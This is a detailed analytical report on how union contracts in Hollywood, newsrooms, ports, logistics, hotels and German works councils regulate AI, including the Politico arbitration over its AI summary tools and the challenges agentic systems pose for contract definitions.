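The notice is more useful to the guild as information. The 2023 contract gave the guild no clear right to learn that a studio was selling scripts for training. If studios report their licenses and disclose the prices in the meetings that follow, the guild can enter the 2030 talks knowing what AI developers pay for its members' work. But a developer that trains on a script in 2027 will still have the model in 2030, and paragraph G.2 doesn't let a writer demand that the developer remove the script or retrain the model without it.

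## What do newsroom contracts require, and how has an arbitrator read them?

News publishers usually negotiate one at a time, so a reporter's rights over AI can differ between newsrooms in the same city. In May 2025 the NewsGuild (2025) counted "over 35" contracts with explicit AI provisions. Its president, Jon Schleuss, put the number between 85 and 90 in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). That total counts a contract that bans layoffs the same as one that promises meetings, and it leaves out newsrooms that belong to the Writers Guild of America East, such as ABC News.

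### What publishers have agreed to

FT Specialist, a branch of the Financial Times, has a contract that requires it to talk to its union before introducing any "new technology," and the union can then insist on prompt bargaining over the effects, according to Nieman Lab (2024). The clause doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so the publisher can't avoid it by arguing that a tool isn't generative. But the publisher still decides whether to buy the tool, and the two sides could disagree about whether an AI feature added to an old program is "new." ABC News must also give notice before it brings AI systems into newsroom workflows, and must negotiate over their impact, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

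Human review clauses differ mainly in how much they specify. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, Lifehacker and PC Mag, agreed in 2024 that it would produce AI content only "with the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities." An engineer who checks that the software is running doesn't meet that standard. The contract doesn't otherwise restrict the software, which could draft a whole article for an editor to review. The nonprofit MinnPost agreed that a person must edit and fact-check all AI-generated content. Because that contract names both steps, it's easier to prove that somebody skipped one.

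Ziff Davis must also tell readers when it uses AI. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* quotes a clause that requires a label on anything AI helps to "create, curate, or modify, in whole or in part," for a publication that carries union members' bylines. Read literally, the clause covers an article in which an AI spell-checker fixed one comma. If the publisher labeled every such article, readers would learn very little from the label.

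Byline clauses protect a journalist's name. Ziff Davis agreed not to use generative AI to impersonate an employee without consent. That same month, the new owners of a defunct technology blog were publishing AI text under its former writers' names. Digiday's *Gannett's new contract language around AI unsettles local union* reports that the media company Future agreed to "protection from byline misuse on articles using generative AI."

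Unions have had less success with a right to refuse AI work. Journalists at The Seattle Times proposed a right to choose when and how they would use AI, and management struck out the union's whole AI proposal, according to NewsGuild's *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*. Under The New Republic's contract, generative AI "may be used" by employees in the unit as a "complementary tool," but not as the primary tool. An employee could argue that "may" leaves the choice to them, but the magazine could answer that it only gives permission and that an editor can still assign the work. Hollywood writers have a clearer rule, since a studio can't require them to use ChatGPT.

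A clause about AI can also favor the publisher. In April 2024 the newspaper chain Gannett sent its union in Rochester, New York, a draft that allowed AI to generate news content "supplementary to local news reporting." Less than two weeks later it sent another draft without that limit. If the union had signed the second draft, it would have had trouble objecting when the company used AI to write local news, and it might have waived its right to bargain over that decision.

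### Promises about jobs

The strongest clauses restrict layoffs, but they protect different people:

| Employer | Protection |
|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | No layoffs or cuts in base salary because of generative AI |
| The New Republic | No layoffs or pay cuts because of AI, and no using AI to fill vacancies |
| ABC News | No layoffs of current employees because of generative AI |
| Associated Press | No use of AI to displace staff |
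| Politico | Higher severance pay if a layoff is related to AI |

The Associated Press and Politico terms come from the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. Only The New Republic's clause expressly covers vacancies. A publisher without such a clause could wait for a copy editor to retire and then give the work to software, without laying anyone off.

Buyouts raise a similar problem because a journalist who accepts one has left voluntarily, so the union would struggle to show that AI displaced them. The Associated Press offered buyouts to more than 120 staff members as it announced a shift toward AI and video, according to its union. Every clause in the table also requires proof that AI caused the loss, and a publisher with falling revenue can usually point to another cause.

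Older clauses on automation and subcontracting may be more useful. A New York Times Guild negotiator told the NewsGuild that these clauses already protect jobs at the Times, and credited them with saving many sports desk jobs when the company argued that it was subcontracting the work to The Athletic.

### Politico's clause and its two products

The PEN Guild, a NewsGuild unit, represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, has a section on AI with separate rules on notice and on quality.

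According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. If Politico or its employees use AI to assist in "newsgathering," such as the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information," they must follow Politico's standards of journalistic ethics "and involve human oversight." MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes this rule as Politico's formal AI policy, but the rule matches the union's account of the contract.

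In August 2024 Politico put AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage, and did so again for the vice presidential debate that fall. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants," which Politico's Stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025).

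In March 2025 Politico launched Report Builder, developed with Capitol AI. It let subscribers to the premium service Politico Pro generate policy reports of about 500 words from Politico's archive, with headlines and citations to reporters' articles. The union found a report stating that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. The tool also invented lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

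NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the first grievances to August 2024 and describes them as covering both products. But they can only have concerned the convention summaries, because Report Builder launched seven months later. Management didn't resolve the complaints, and the union took both products to arbitration.

### Management's case

At the hearing on July 11, 2025, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom." Asked about its errors, he said, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article." Management also argued that its normal editorial standards did not apply to its experimental AI tools, according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), which draws on Nieman Lab's report of the transcript.

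This argument has some merit. A subscriber who asks software for a report on a niche policy knows that no reporter wrote it. Publishers also test many products, and holding every prototype to the standard of a front-page story would slow testing.

But the quality rule covers AI used by "Politico or its employees," with no exception for other departments. Politico was also well past private testing. It was selling the reports under its own brand to people who pay for accurate policy news, and it had published the convention summaries on its homepage.

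On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union. NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse* reports that he found Politico had broken both the notice rule and the oversight rule. Most of what is publicly known about his reasoning comes from the union side. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief accepted the result, telling staff, "We respect the decision that was made" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

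### What counted as newsgathering

The duty of human oversight applies only to newsgathering, so the union could not have won on that point unless the arbitrator read "newsgathering" fairly broadly.

Live Summaries fit the definition fairly easily. The software took in what people said at an event and condensed it for readers, which sounds like "collection" and "recording." AI CERTS's *Labor Contracts Shape AI Rollouts After Landmark Ruling* reports that the arbitrator considered this newsgathering regardless of which department ran the software. The source is weak, since it is a post by a company that sells AI certifications and doesn't quote the award on this point, but the outcome of the case supports its account.

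Report Builder is a harder case because it only rearranged articles that reporters had already published, and "newsgathering" ordinarily means work done before publication. The union's best argument rested on the word "organization," since a program that sorts an archive into a report is organizing information. The arbitrator evidently accepted that argument or one like it.

Without those examples, the result might have been different. In January 2026, journalists at the Idaho Statesman were negotiating with its owner, McClatchy, over a draft clause that would bar generative AI from newsgathering. According to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026), the draft described newsgathering as "activities such as interviewing sources and submitting public records requests." Neither of Politico's products did anything similar. McClatchy had more reason to keep the definition narrow, because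 the Idaho clause would ban AI from the activities it covers, while Politico's permits AI under supervision.

The Idaho union wanted a separate sentence requiring human review of any content "created by Generative AI." McClatchy crossed the sentence out and suggested inserting "substantially" before "created." With that change, if software rewrites a reporter's story for a new audience, McClatchy could say that the reporter substantially created the new version and that nobody has to review it.

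### What affected job duties

Politico had to give the union notice only if a tool materially affected job duties or could lead to layoffs. The PEN Guild's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, told the Reuters Institute that the union had not seen any layoffs due to AI. The arbitrator still found that Politico should have given notice of both products, so he can't have required an actual job loss.

The convention summaries met the test because political reporters cover conventions live, and Politico had software produce some of that coverage instead. This substitution resembles the contracting out of maintenance work in *Fibreboard*.

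Politico could argue that Report Builder took over nobody's duties, because no reporter had ever written custom reports on demand. The union's lawyer, Amos Laor, has argued that journalistic integrity is tied to reporters' reputations, their relationship with readers and their "ability to perform their duties." On this view, an unreliable report that cites a journalist's work makes the job harder, because sources and readers may blame the journalist for the mistakes. This account of reporting is plausible, but it would make almost any bad AI product a change in job duties. The published passages of the award don't show whether the arbitrator adopted this view.

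### What human oversight required

The arbitrator found that Politico had posted Live Summaries in prime homepage positions without human editing, outside its normal content system, and had left errors uncorrected. Report Builder's output received no editorial review.

People were involved in both products, but not in a way that satisfied the contract. Someone at Politico chose and launched the tools, and the union said before the hearing that errors in the summaries had been "quietly removed." That is consistent with the finding on corrections if the finding refers to Politico's normal procedure, in which a newsroom acknowledges a mistake publicly. MediaPost describes the summary tool as under editorial control, but so fast that editors could barely keep up.

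The award therefore supports reading "human oversight" as the kind of editing a reporter's copy would get, not just a person's involvement somewhere in the process. It doesn't settle how thorough the editing must be. If an editor had glanced at each summary for two seconds before approving it, Politico could at least have argued that it met the requirement, and a later case may depend on whether such a brief review is enough.

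Oversight and ethical standards are also separate requirements. An unedited summary could comply fully with the Stylebook and still lack oversight. If an editor read a summary carefully but missed an error, Politico would have provided oversight but might still have breached its ethical standards, for example by refusing to publish a correction.

In the award's most widely quoted passage, the arbitrator wrote that if the goal is speed, "AI is the clear winner," but that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output." He also called some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd," according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*.

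The findings on notice and editing matter more to the next case than these lines do. The errors helped prove that nobody was checking, but Politico would have broken the notice rule even with flawless software. The words "yet" and "in these instances" also limit the comparison to the tools the arbitrator considered. A publisher with a much better model could argue that the comparison no longer holds, but under a clause like Politico's it would still need to notify the union and assign an editor.

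### What the award binds

The award binds only Politico and the PEN Guild. An arbitrator at another newspaper doesn't have to follow it, and has less reason to if that newspaper's clause is worded differently. A later arbitrator at Politico could also depart from it, though most would hesitate to reinterpret the same sentence. It is therefore only loosely what the union called "an important precedent for the entire U.S. news industry." The award probably has more influence in negotiations, where unions can cite it to show that an AI clause is enforceable, and publishers can cite it as a reason not to sign one.

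The remedy went further than the contract required. After months of talks, the union announced on May 22, 2026 that Politico would shut down Report Builder and would not revive Live Summaries. This was a negotiated settlement, so it doesn't show that an arbitrator would order a publisher to withdraw a product. The notice rule gave the union no veto, so Politico could probably have launched the summaries lawfully if it had notified the union, bargained in good faith and put an editor in charge.

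Report Builder would have been harder to bring into compliance because it produced reports on demand. An editor would have had to read each report before the subscriber saw it, which would have made the product much slower and raised its cost.

Politico has since started testing a way for energy subscribers to use its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A subscriber could ask one of those chatbots for a report much like those Report Builder used to write, with no editor involved. But the oversight rule covers AI that Politico or its employees use to assist in their newsgathering, and the subscriber is using another company's AI. The union would have a better chance under the notice rule if it could show that the service affects reporters' duties.

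### McClatchy and the byline strikes

McClatchy's unions have a similar dispute over notice. The company uses a "content scaling agent," built on Anthropic's Claude, to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee, the Kansas City Star, the Idaho Statesman and several Washington newsrooms filed grievances alleging that McClatchy broke clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes. The company could argue that the tool only speeds up summaries and rewrites that editors already assigned. The unions can point out that the tool produces new articles, which reporters then have to check for errors.

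Union contracts have already changed the bylines readers see on AI-generated stories. McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, Kathy Vetter, said the company would put a reporter's byline on AI-generated content wherever a union contract didn't prohibit it. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, such stories carried the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance. Every journalist there later signed a union card. Reporters at the Sacramento Bee, which ratified AI provisions in February 2026, withheld their names, so the paper credited the editor instead.

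Reporters in Idaho worried, however, that withholding their bylines from AI versions of their stories would make them fall behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track. The AI versions also stay online without the bylines.

Journalists at two Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, began a 14-day byline strike on October 28, 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. They objected to DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarizes the papers' coverage on their websites. In one instance that month, it replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). The journalists have a right to withhold their names for reasons of integrity, but they could only demand that the owner, USA TODAY Co. (formerly Gannett), pause the chatbot.

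The union says DeeperDive violates the company's own standard, which requires a "human in the loop" before publication. Politico's journalists could take a similar complaint to an arbitrator because their contract made the company's ethical standards enforceable. A company policy that isn't in the contract is usually much harder to enforce, and the company can rewrite it.

### Strikes over whether to write it down

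Several of the largest disputes of 2026 are about this difference between a policy and a contract. The New York Times' editorial principles already prohibit using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. But in April 2026 its managers rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including a requirement for human oversight, because they want flexibility as the technology changes. The company did offer not to create digital replicas of reporters without their consent. Union members planned a protest over AI and health care costs outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala in September (Katz 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

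ProPublica's journalists went on strike for 24 hours in April, after more than two years of negotiations. They wanted a ban on AI-related layoffs, among other terms. Tyson Evans, the newsroom's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that it was "too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up" and therefore too soon to make commitments in a multiyear contract.

That objection is reasonable against a clause that names particular products or bans particular uses. It is much less convincing against a rule that a person must review AI content before publication, because that rule doesn't depend on how the software works. If the software became so reliable that review was a waste of time, the publisher could ask to change the rule in the next contract. Until then, it would pay for editing it might not need.

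The Seattle Times rejected the union's proposals in the spring but later agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*. Journalists picketed on September 30 because other roles, such as copy editors and photographers, remained unprotected. Copy editing is one of the easier newsroom jobs to hand to a language model.

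Journalists at Reuters have worked under an expired contract since December 2025. On November 16, 2026, 94% of those voting authorized a strike, with nearly 96% of the almost 300-person unit taking part, according to NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). The union says management rejected adequate human oversight of AI content, compensation for people whose jobs AI eliminates, and a share of AI licensing revenue like the one journalists receive at *Le Monde*. Pay was also a major issue. If the bargaining committee calls the strike, it would be the first open-ended stoppage at Reuters since 1980, according to a Poynter report quoted in Culpepper's *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (2026).

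## What do contracts in other industries regulate?

Outside media and entertainment, unions bargain over how employers introduce technology, which jobs remain, and what managers may do with the data it collects. They rarely bargain over authorship or likeness. The share of AI licensing revenue that Reuters journalists want matters only to people whose work an AI developer would pay for, while compensation for a job lost to AI matters as much to a hotel cook or a crane operator as to a journalist.

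Most of these contracts don't define AI. They use a broader term and tie the employer's duty to an event, such as a purchase or a lost job:

| Agreement | Term for the technology | What triggers the duty | What workers get | Is consent required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast ports | "New technology" | A plan to introduce it | Bargaining over staffing before the purchase | No, but full automation is banned |
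| UPS | "Technological change" | New equipment that alters or cuts jobs | Notice, a meeting and any new work | No |
| Las Vegas hotels | AI, robotics or other new technology | Its introduction, or a later job loss | Notice, retraining and severance | No |
| Microsoft | AI technology | An effect on union members' work | Notice | No |
| Irish public service | AI and "related technologies" | None | No specific protection from AI | No, the unions agree to cooperate |
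| German workplaces | Systems that can monitor employees | Introducing or using one | Negotiated rules on its use | Yes, from the works council |

None of these arrangements gives an individual worker anything like an actor's right to refuse a digital replica. The nearest equivalent is in Germany, where an elected works council consents on behalf of everyone in the workplace.

### Ports that must keep an operator

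The dockworkers' contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The International Longshoremen's Association signed it with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators. The contract, USMX's *Master Contract*, runs until September 30, 2030. It bans "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction."

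That ban alone would stop very little, because a terminal where one person supervises 20 machines and restarts them when they jam is not devoid of human interaction. The union gets its real protection from narrower rules. Employers may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. They may install new remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, but a union member must control the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks. When ship and truck work happen at the same time, each machine needs at least one operator.

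Unlike the Hollywood directors' promise, this rule sets how many people must do the work, so an employer can't assign one operator to five screens during those periods. But when the cranes serve only ships, the two sides negotiate staffing port by port, and stacking cranes already in use keep their existing arrangements.

For most other technology, an employer must complete a set procedure before it buys the equipment or software. It notifies a joint committee and the local union, and the local parties have 120 days to negotiate. If they don't agree, the committee has 30 days to settle the open issues. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the case. If a dispute goes through every stage, the employer could wait about seven months, plus however long the hearing takes.

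The arbitrator's ruling is binding, so the union doesn't have a veto. But the union gets to bargain while the employer can still choose different equipment, whereas ordinary bargaining over effects starts after the employer has chosen.

The contract doesn't define "new technology," but that matters less than a vague definition does in Hollywood. A minor change can skip the procedure only if it doesn't affect staffing, job functions or hours and the committee's union and employer chairs both agree. An employer that considers its software trivial therefore has to persuade the union first, whereas a studio can decide for itself that a program is traditional AI, start using it, and wait for a grievance.

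The penalties are also unusually concrete. The union can ask for an audit of any technology that has been through the procedure, to check whether it works as the employer said it would. If an independent auditor finds a violation, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into a fund that supplements workers' wages. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

### Severance for hotel workers

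The Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with the big Las Vegas casino companies allow a hotel to automate a job but require it to pay the person who held it. The parties hadn't released the official wording when The Nevada Independent reported on the deals, so the public account of the terms comes mainly from the union's secretary-treasurer, Ted Pappageorge.

Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reports that Caesars must give six months' notice before it introduces AI, robotics "or other new technology." If the clause is that broad, it would cover a check-in kiosk whether or not the kiosk counts as AI. The union also has a say in choosing prototypes and vendors, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023). Workers affected by the technology can get training,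 and those who lose their jobs receive $2,000 for each year of service and six more months of health and pension benefits.

A bartender with 12 years at the hotel would get $24,000, and one hired last year would get $2,000. This resembles the "Tilly tax" idea for synthetic performers and has the same strengths and weaknesses, but the money goes to the person who lost the job.

The union also tried to cover software that becomes capable of replacing people only after the hotel has installed it. In *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*, an article on the Culinary Union's site, Pappageorge says that AI "learns," so a system may have no effect at first and eliminate jobs later, at which point "our language kicks in." This is a sensible reading of how companies adopt AI, but by then six months' notice of the original purchase no longer helps, and workers have to rely on retraining and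 severance. The union may also have to prove that a program installed three years earlier caused the job losses. Journalists face the same problem with promises against AI layoffs.

### Drones, routes and notice

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters represents drivers and package handlers at UPS. Its *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) defines "technological change" as a change in equipment or materials that substantially alters the work, pay, hours or conditions of a job classification, or reduces the number of people in it.

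The phrase "equipment or materials" in the UPS contract avoids any argument over what AI is, but it fits software poorly. UPS could argue that a new routing algorithm is neither. The union could argue that the algorithm runs on the device a driver carries, so changing the algorithm changes the device. The dockworkers avoided this dispute by naming software in their contract.

UPS must give the union written details of a technological change at least 45 days before they meet about it. Except in an emergency, UPS can't make the change until that meeting is over. If the technology creates work that replaces or modifies union members' work, union members get to do the new work. Disputes not resolved at the meeting go to a grievance panel and, if necessary, an arbitrator.

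Under a separate rule for drones and driverless vehicles, UPS must give six months' notice and "bargain the effects of any such change." Any disagreement goes through the grievance procedure. The clause does not require UPS to bargain over whether to use drones, or expressly make it wait for the dispute to end. It is therefore weaker than the Teamsters (2023) suggested in a summary for members, which said that the new language "prevents the introduction" of drones and driverless vehicles during the contract without bargaining.

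Some newer clauses name AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Teamsters reached a tentative deal with DHL in March 2026 that includes "safeguards against AI-driven routing systems that undermine seniority." Seniority rules commonly let longer-serving workers choose their routes or shifts first. Software that assigns routes by predicted speed could take away that choice without eliminating jobs, so a clause that covered only layoffs would not prevent this.

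The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the NewsGuild's parent union, has negotiated AI terms at Microsoft, including at its game company ZeniMax. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* explains that Microsoft must notify the union when AI "impacts work performed by bargaining-unit employees." A telecom contract at Frontier Communications in California sets up a structure for discussing AI tools. CWA calls this "a seat at the table," though it does not include a vote.

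A contract can also commit a union to cooperating with the use of AI. Under Ireland's Public Service Agreement for 2024–2026, the unions promised "cooperation with change and the use of technology to deliver services digitally," including AI, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025). If a civil servant objected to a new AI system, these terms would help the government more than the union.

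### How common are technology clauses?

The UC Berkeley Labor Center keeps the main American inventory of technology provisions in union contracts. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 contracts and collected provisions from over 175 of them. That share, roughly a third, isn't a national estimate, because Kresge built the inventory to show the range of strategies, not to measure how common they are. The inventory also includes long-standing provisions that never mention AI.

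Kresge told Malone, who writes a newsletter for the news site Technical.ly, that recent agreements are "more directly tied to how particular systems are implemented and used." The newsletter describes clauses that protect employees from blame for an automated system's errors, and others that stop productivity gains from turning into heavier workloads. Some require human oversight of decisions about safety or discipline. In a hospital, a clause like that could support a nurse who acted on their own clinical judgment after software rated a patient low risk.

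Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025 to estimate how many people such clauses cover (*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, 2026). The questions were about electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers, so they left out most generative AI.

| Members' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one provision on monitoring or tracking | 38% |
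| Notice before the employer introduces it | 23% |
| An explanation of how it will use the data | 18% |
| A right to correct the data | 12% |
| Don't know | 42% |

Because 42% of members answered "don't know", coverage could be anywhere from 38%, if none of them had such a clause, to about 80%, if all of them did. Both figures assume that the other members remembered their contracts correctly. The 42% is a problem for a union whatever their contracts contain, since members who don't know about a clause are unlikely to report that their employer has broken it.

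Among members whose union last bargained in 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one of these provisions, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. So the recent attention to AI hasn't yet produced a clear rise in rules on monitoring. Industries with more monitoring don't necessarily have more protections, either. Workers in manufacturing and retail report above-average monitoring, but union members in those industries were among the least likely to report protections.

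Members with a clause were more likely to feel they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used them. Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the clauses caused this. Members who follow union business closely might know more about both the contract and the software.

European contracts show a similar gap. *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, analyzed 30 agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management, half of them from Spain. Of these, 22 covered training and 18 involved employees or unions in introducing new technology. Only three dealt with AI that monitors workers, and only one with AI used to recruit them, organize their work or assess them. Because the researchers chose agreements that mentioned the subject, these figures can't show how common AI clauses are. They do suggest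 that negotiators find it much easier to agree on training than on limits to surveillance.

### The German works council

A German works council is a body of representatives that employees can elect at any workplace with at least five employees. It is separate from the unions that negotiate wages. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for employers, describes co-determination as "a veto right," which means that where it applies, the employer can't proceed without the council's agreement.

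For AI, the most important trigger is monitoring. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance, and the courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The veto is therefore closer to the dockworkers' arbitration procedure than Brenscheidt's phrase suggests, although the council has it by law and doesn't have to negotiate for it.

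This trigger covers different software than the Hollywood definitions do. In 2024 the Hamburg Labor Court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see the data. The veto therefore did not apply to that use of a chatbot, although it can apply to an attendance spreadsheet. The result would probably be different if the company provided the accounts and could read the logs.

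Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists recruitment, workforce planning and performance management among the uses of AI that employers are adopting, and advises companies to check early whether they must involve their works council. A large company may have dozens of such systems. At IBM, the works council for the whole corporate group wanted a framework agreement to simplify negotiations over future AI applications, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2022), a foundation linked to Germany's unions. The council already had a framework for ordinary IT and had found that it worked well.

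Deutsche Telekom and its group works council define AI in a manifesto published by WageIndicator. The definition covers learning systems that independently recognize patterns, draw conclusions, and prepare or make decisions. A program that ranks employees for promotion is AI under this definition because it prepares a decision. It would probably be traditional AI under the screenwriters' contract, where the test is whether a system produces content.

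### Software that schedules, scores and disciplines

Hertel-Fernandez found in an earlier survey that 40% of American workers get their schedules or tasks at least partly from automated tools. Contracts that cover this kind of software usually let employers use it but limit how they can act on its output.

UPS and the Teamsters have one of the clearest limits on discipline based on tracking data. Under their earlier contract, UPS couldn't discharge a driver based solely on GPS, telematics (data from sensors in the vehicle) or a similar successor system. In 2023 they extended the rule to any discipline of any employee. The Teamsters' summary leaves out an exception for dishonesty. The contract defines dishonesty as an intent to defraud the company, so misremembering what the GPS recorded isn't enough to qualify.

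UPS must also disable the recording and monitoring functions of cameras that face the driver and, on request, show the union that it has done so. Sensors may still sound an alert when a driver seems distracted. During training or the 30-day probationary period, UPS may use them to decide who needs coaching, but it can't use them in any disciplinary process.

Because of the word "solely," a supervisor can still act on GPS data after finding a little supporting evidence. But the clause requires the company to look for that evidence, and a driver can dispute a supervisor's eyewitness account more easily than a sensor reading.

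Some European agreements instead let workers challenge algorithmic decisions. Hilfr, a Danish cleaning platform, takes full responsibility for such decisions under its 2024 agreement with the union 3F, Eurofound reports. It must explain and justify them, and workers can contest them through Denmark's labor dispute system. The agreement also made all the cleaners employees, so their union can bargain over decisions such as task assignments and performance evaluations. In Britain, a 2019 agreement required the delivery company Hermes to change its automated payment system so that drivers received at least the minimum wage, according to Brunnerová and colleagues. It also gave drivers a way to contest decisions made by technology.

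A hypothetical case suggested by Hertel-Fernandez's examples shows the differences. Call centers already use AI assistants that listen to conversations and track their tone and emotion. Suppose a company scores its staff this way and gives the lowest scorers fewer hours. The UPS rule on discipline wouldn't help, because it covers only systems that track an employee's movements. The Las Vegas severance wouldn't apply while everyone still had a job. A clause like Microsoft's would probably require notice, but the company could go ahead after giving it. Under Hilfr's agreement, a worker could demand an explanation and contest the cut in hours. In Germany, the works council could block the system until there were rules on how managers may use the scores.

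The main AI clauses in Hollywood would do even less. The screenwriters' rules on generative AI wouldn't cover scoring software or the promotion program. An actor's consent is required for copying a voice, so it wouldn't apply to a program that only listens to a voice and rates it. Journalists have more reason to worry about being scored, since newsroom leaders at McClatchy already track reporters' page views. Many union contracts require just cause for discipline, so an arbitrator could ask whether a low count proves that a reporter did anything wrong. That wouldn't help a reporter who was never disciplined but stopped getting the good assignments.

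## Where do the definitions fail when AI systems act as agents?

The 2023 contracts work fairly well when a screenwriter asks ChatGPT for a scene, because a person chose the program, typed the request and read the answer. An agentic system, or agent, pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, tools and prompts. For much of what it makes, no person chooses the program, types the request or reads the answer.

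*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project of this kind. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

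The change added about a million lines. A person would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days to keep up. Other copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner reports "manually reading a lot of the code" but doesn't say how much, and spent most of the time monitoring the agents' output and correcting their instructions.

### A film revised overnight

Suppose a studio that has signed the writers', actors' and directors' contracts is making a high-budget film. One evening, a producer gives a team of AI agents a two-page premise, a budget and access to the studio's library of digital replicas. One agent plans the work, while others draft a screenplay, choose replicas for the parts, write prompts for a video generator and check the results. By morning, the producer has a complete script and 12 minutes of footage. For the next month, a writer, a director and several actors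 work on the film by day, and the agents revise it every night.

The ferry film is hypothetical, and the arguments for each side are inferences from the contracts' wording.

### Is a planning agent "operational"?

The agent that drafts the screenplay is generative AI (GAI) under the writers' contract because it learned from data and produces written content. The planning agent's status is less clear. It divides the job into tasks, assigns them and determines when a scene is finished, and a studio could argue that these are "operational" functions, which the definition excludes. The guild could reply that the planning agent writes its instructions in prose and may run on the same model as ChatGPT, which the parties named as GAI.

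Whether the planner counts as GAI or traditional AI matters if it shapes the story. Suppose its task list includes the entry "Scene 14: the captain learns that the first mate sank the lifeboats." A list of such entries is an outline. The rules that protect a writer who receives AI text cover only text from GAI. If the planner counted as traditional AI, the studio could try to treat the list as ordinary assigned material and avoid paying the $23,077 supplement for a writer who starts without assigned material.

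The guild has the better argument here, and the existing text is probably enough for it to win, because a plot outline is "written material" no matter which program wrote it. If the planner only books computer time, its label hardly matters, because the writer never receives anything it writes.

The film actors' definition is easier to evade. It excludes technologies "programmed to perform specific functions," and Sumner gave each agent a single job. One wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. A studio that divided the work on a film this way could argue that each agent performs a specific function and that none of them is GAI, even though they all run on the same general-purpose model. An arbitrator could reject that argument by judging the system as a whole, according to what it delivers. That would be sensible, but the definition does not require it.

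### Who "furnished" the draft?

The writers' contract has separate rules for AI text that a company "furnishes" and for a writer who "uses" GAI. On the ferry film, the agents save a new draft to a shared folder at 4 a.m. and send the writer an automatic message asking for a rewrite of pages 30 to 45.

The draft and the message both came from the studio, because it set up the agents, paid for them and connected them to the folder. Similarly, if payroll software underpays a writer, the studio has underpaid the writer. The studio could argue that it furnished nothing because nobody there had read the draft, chosen it or told the writer to do anything, but this argument is weak. An arbitrator could find the studio responsible by interpreting the agreement, though a sentence making companies responsible for their automated systems would make a hearing unnecessary.

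A studio might do better to argue that the writer used the AI. Suppose the writer comments in the script, "this argument needs more heat," and the studio's agents rewrite the scene overnight. The writer may be happy to agree, because using GAI with the studio's consent doesn't reduce the fee. But a studio that later wanted to reject the script could claim that it never consented. The guild would answer that the studio consented to what its agents do with the writer's comments when it connected them.

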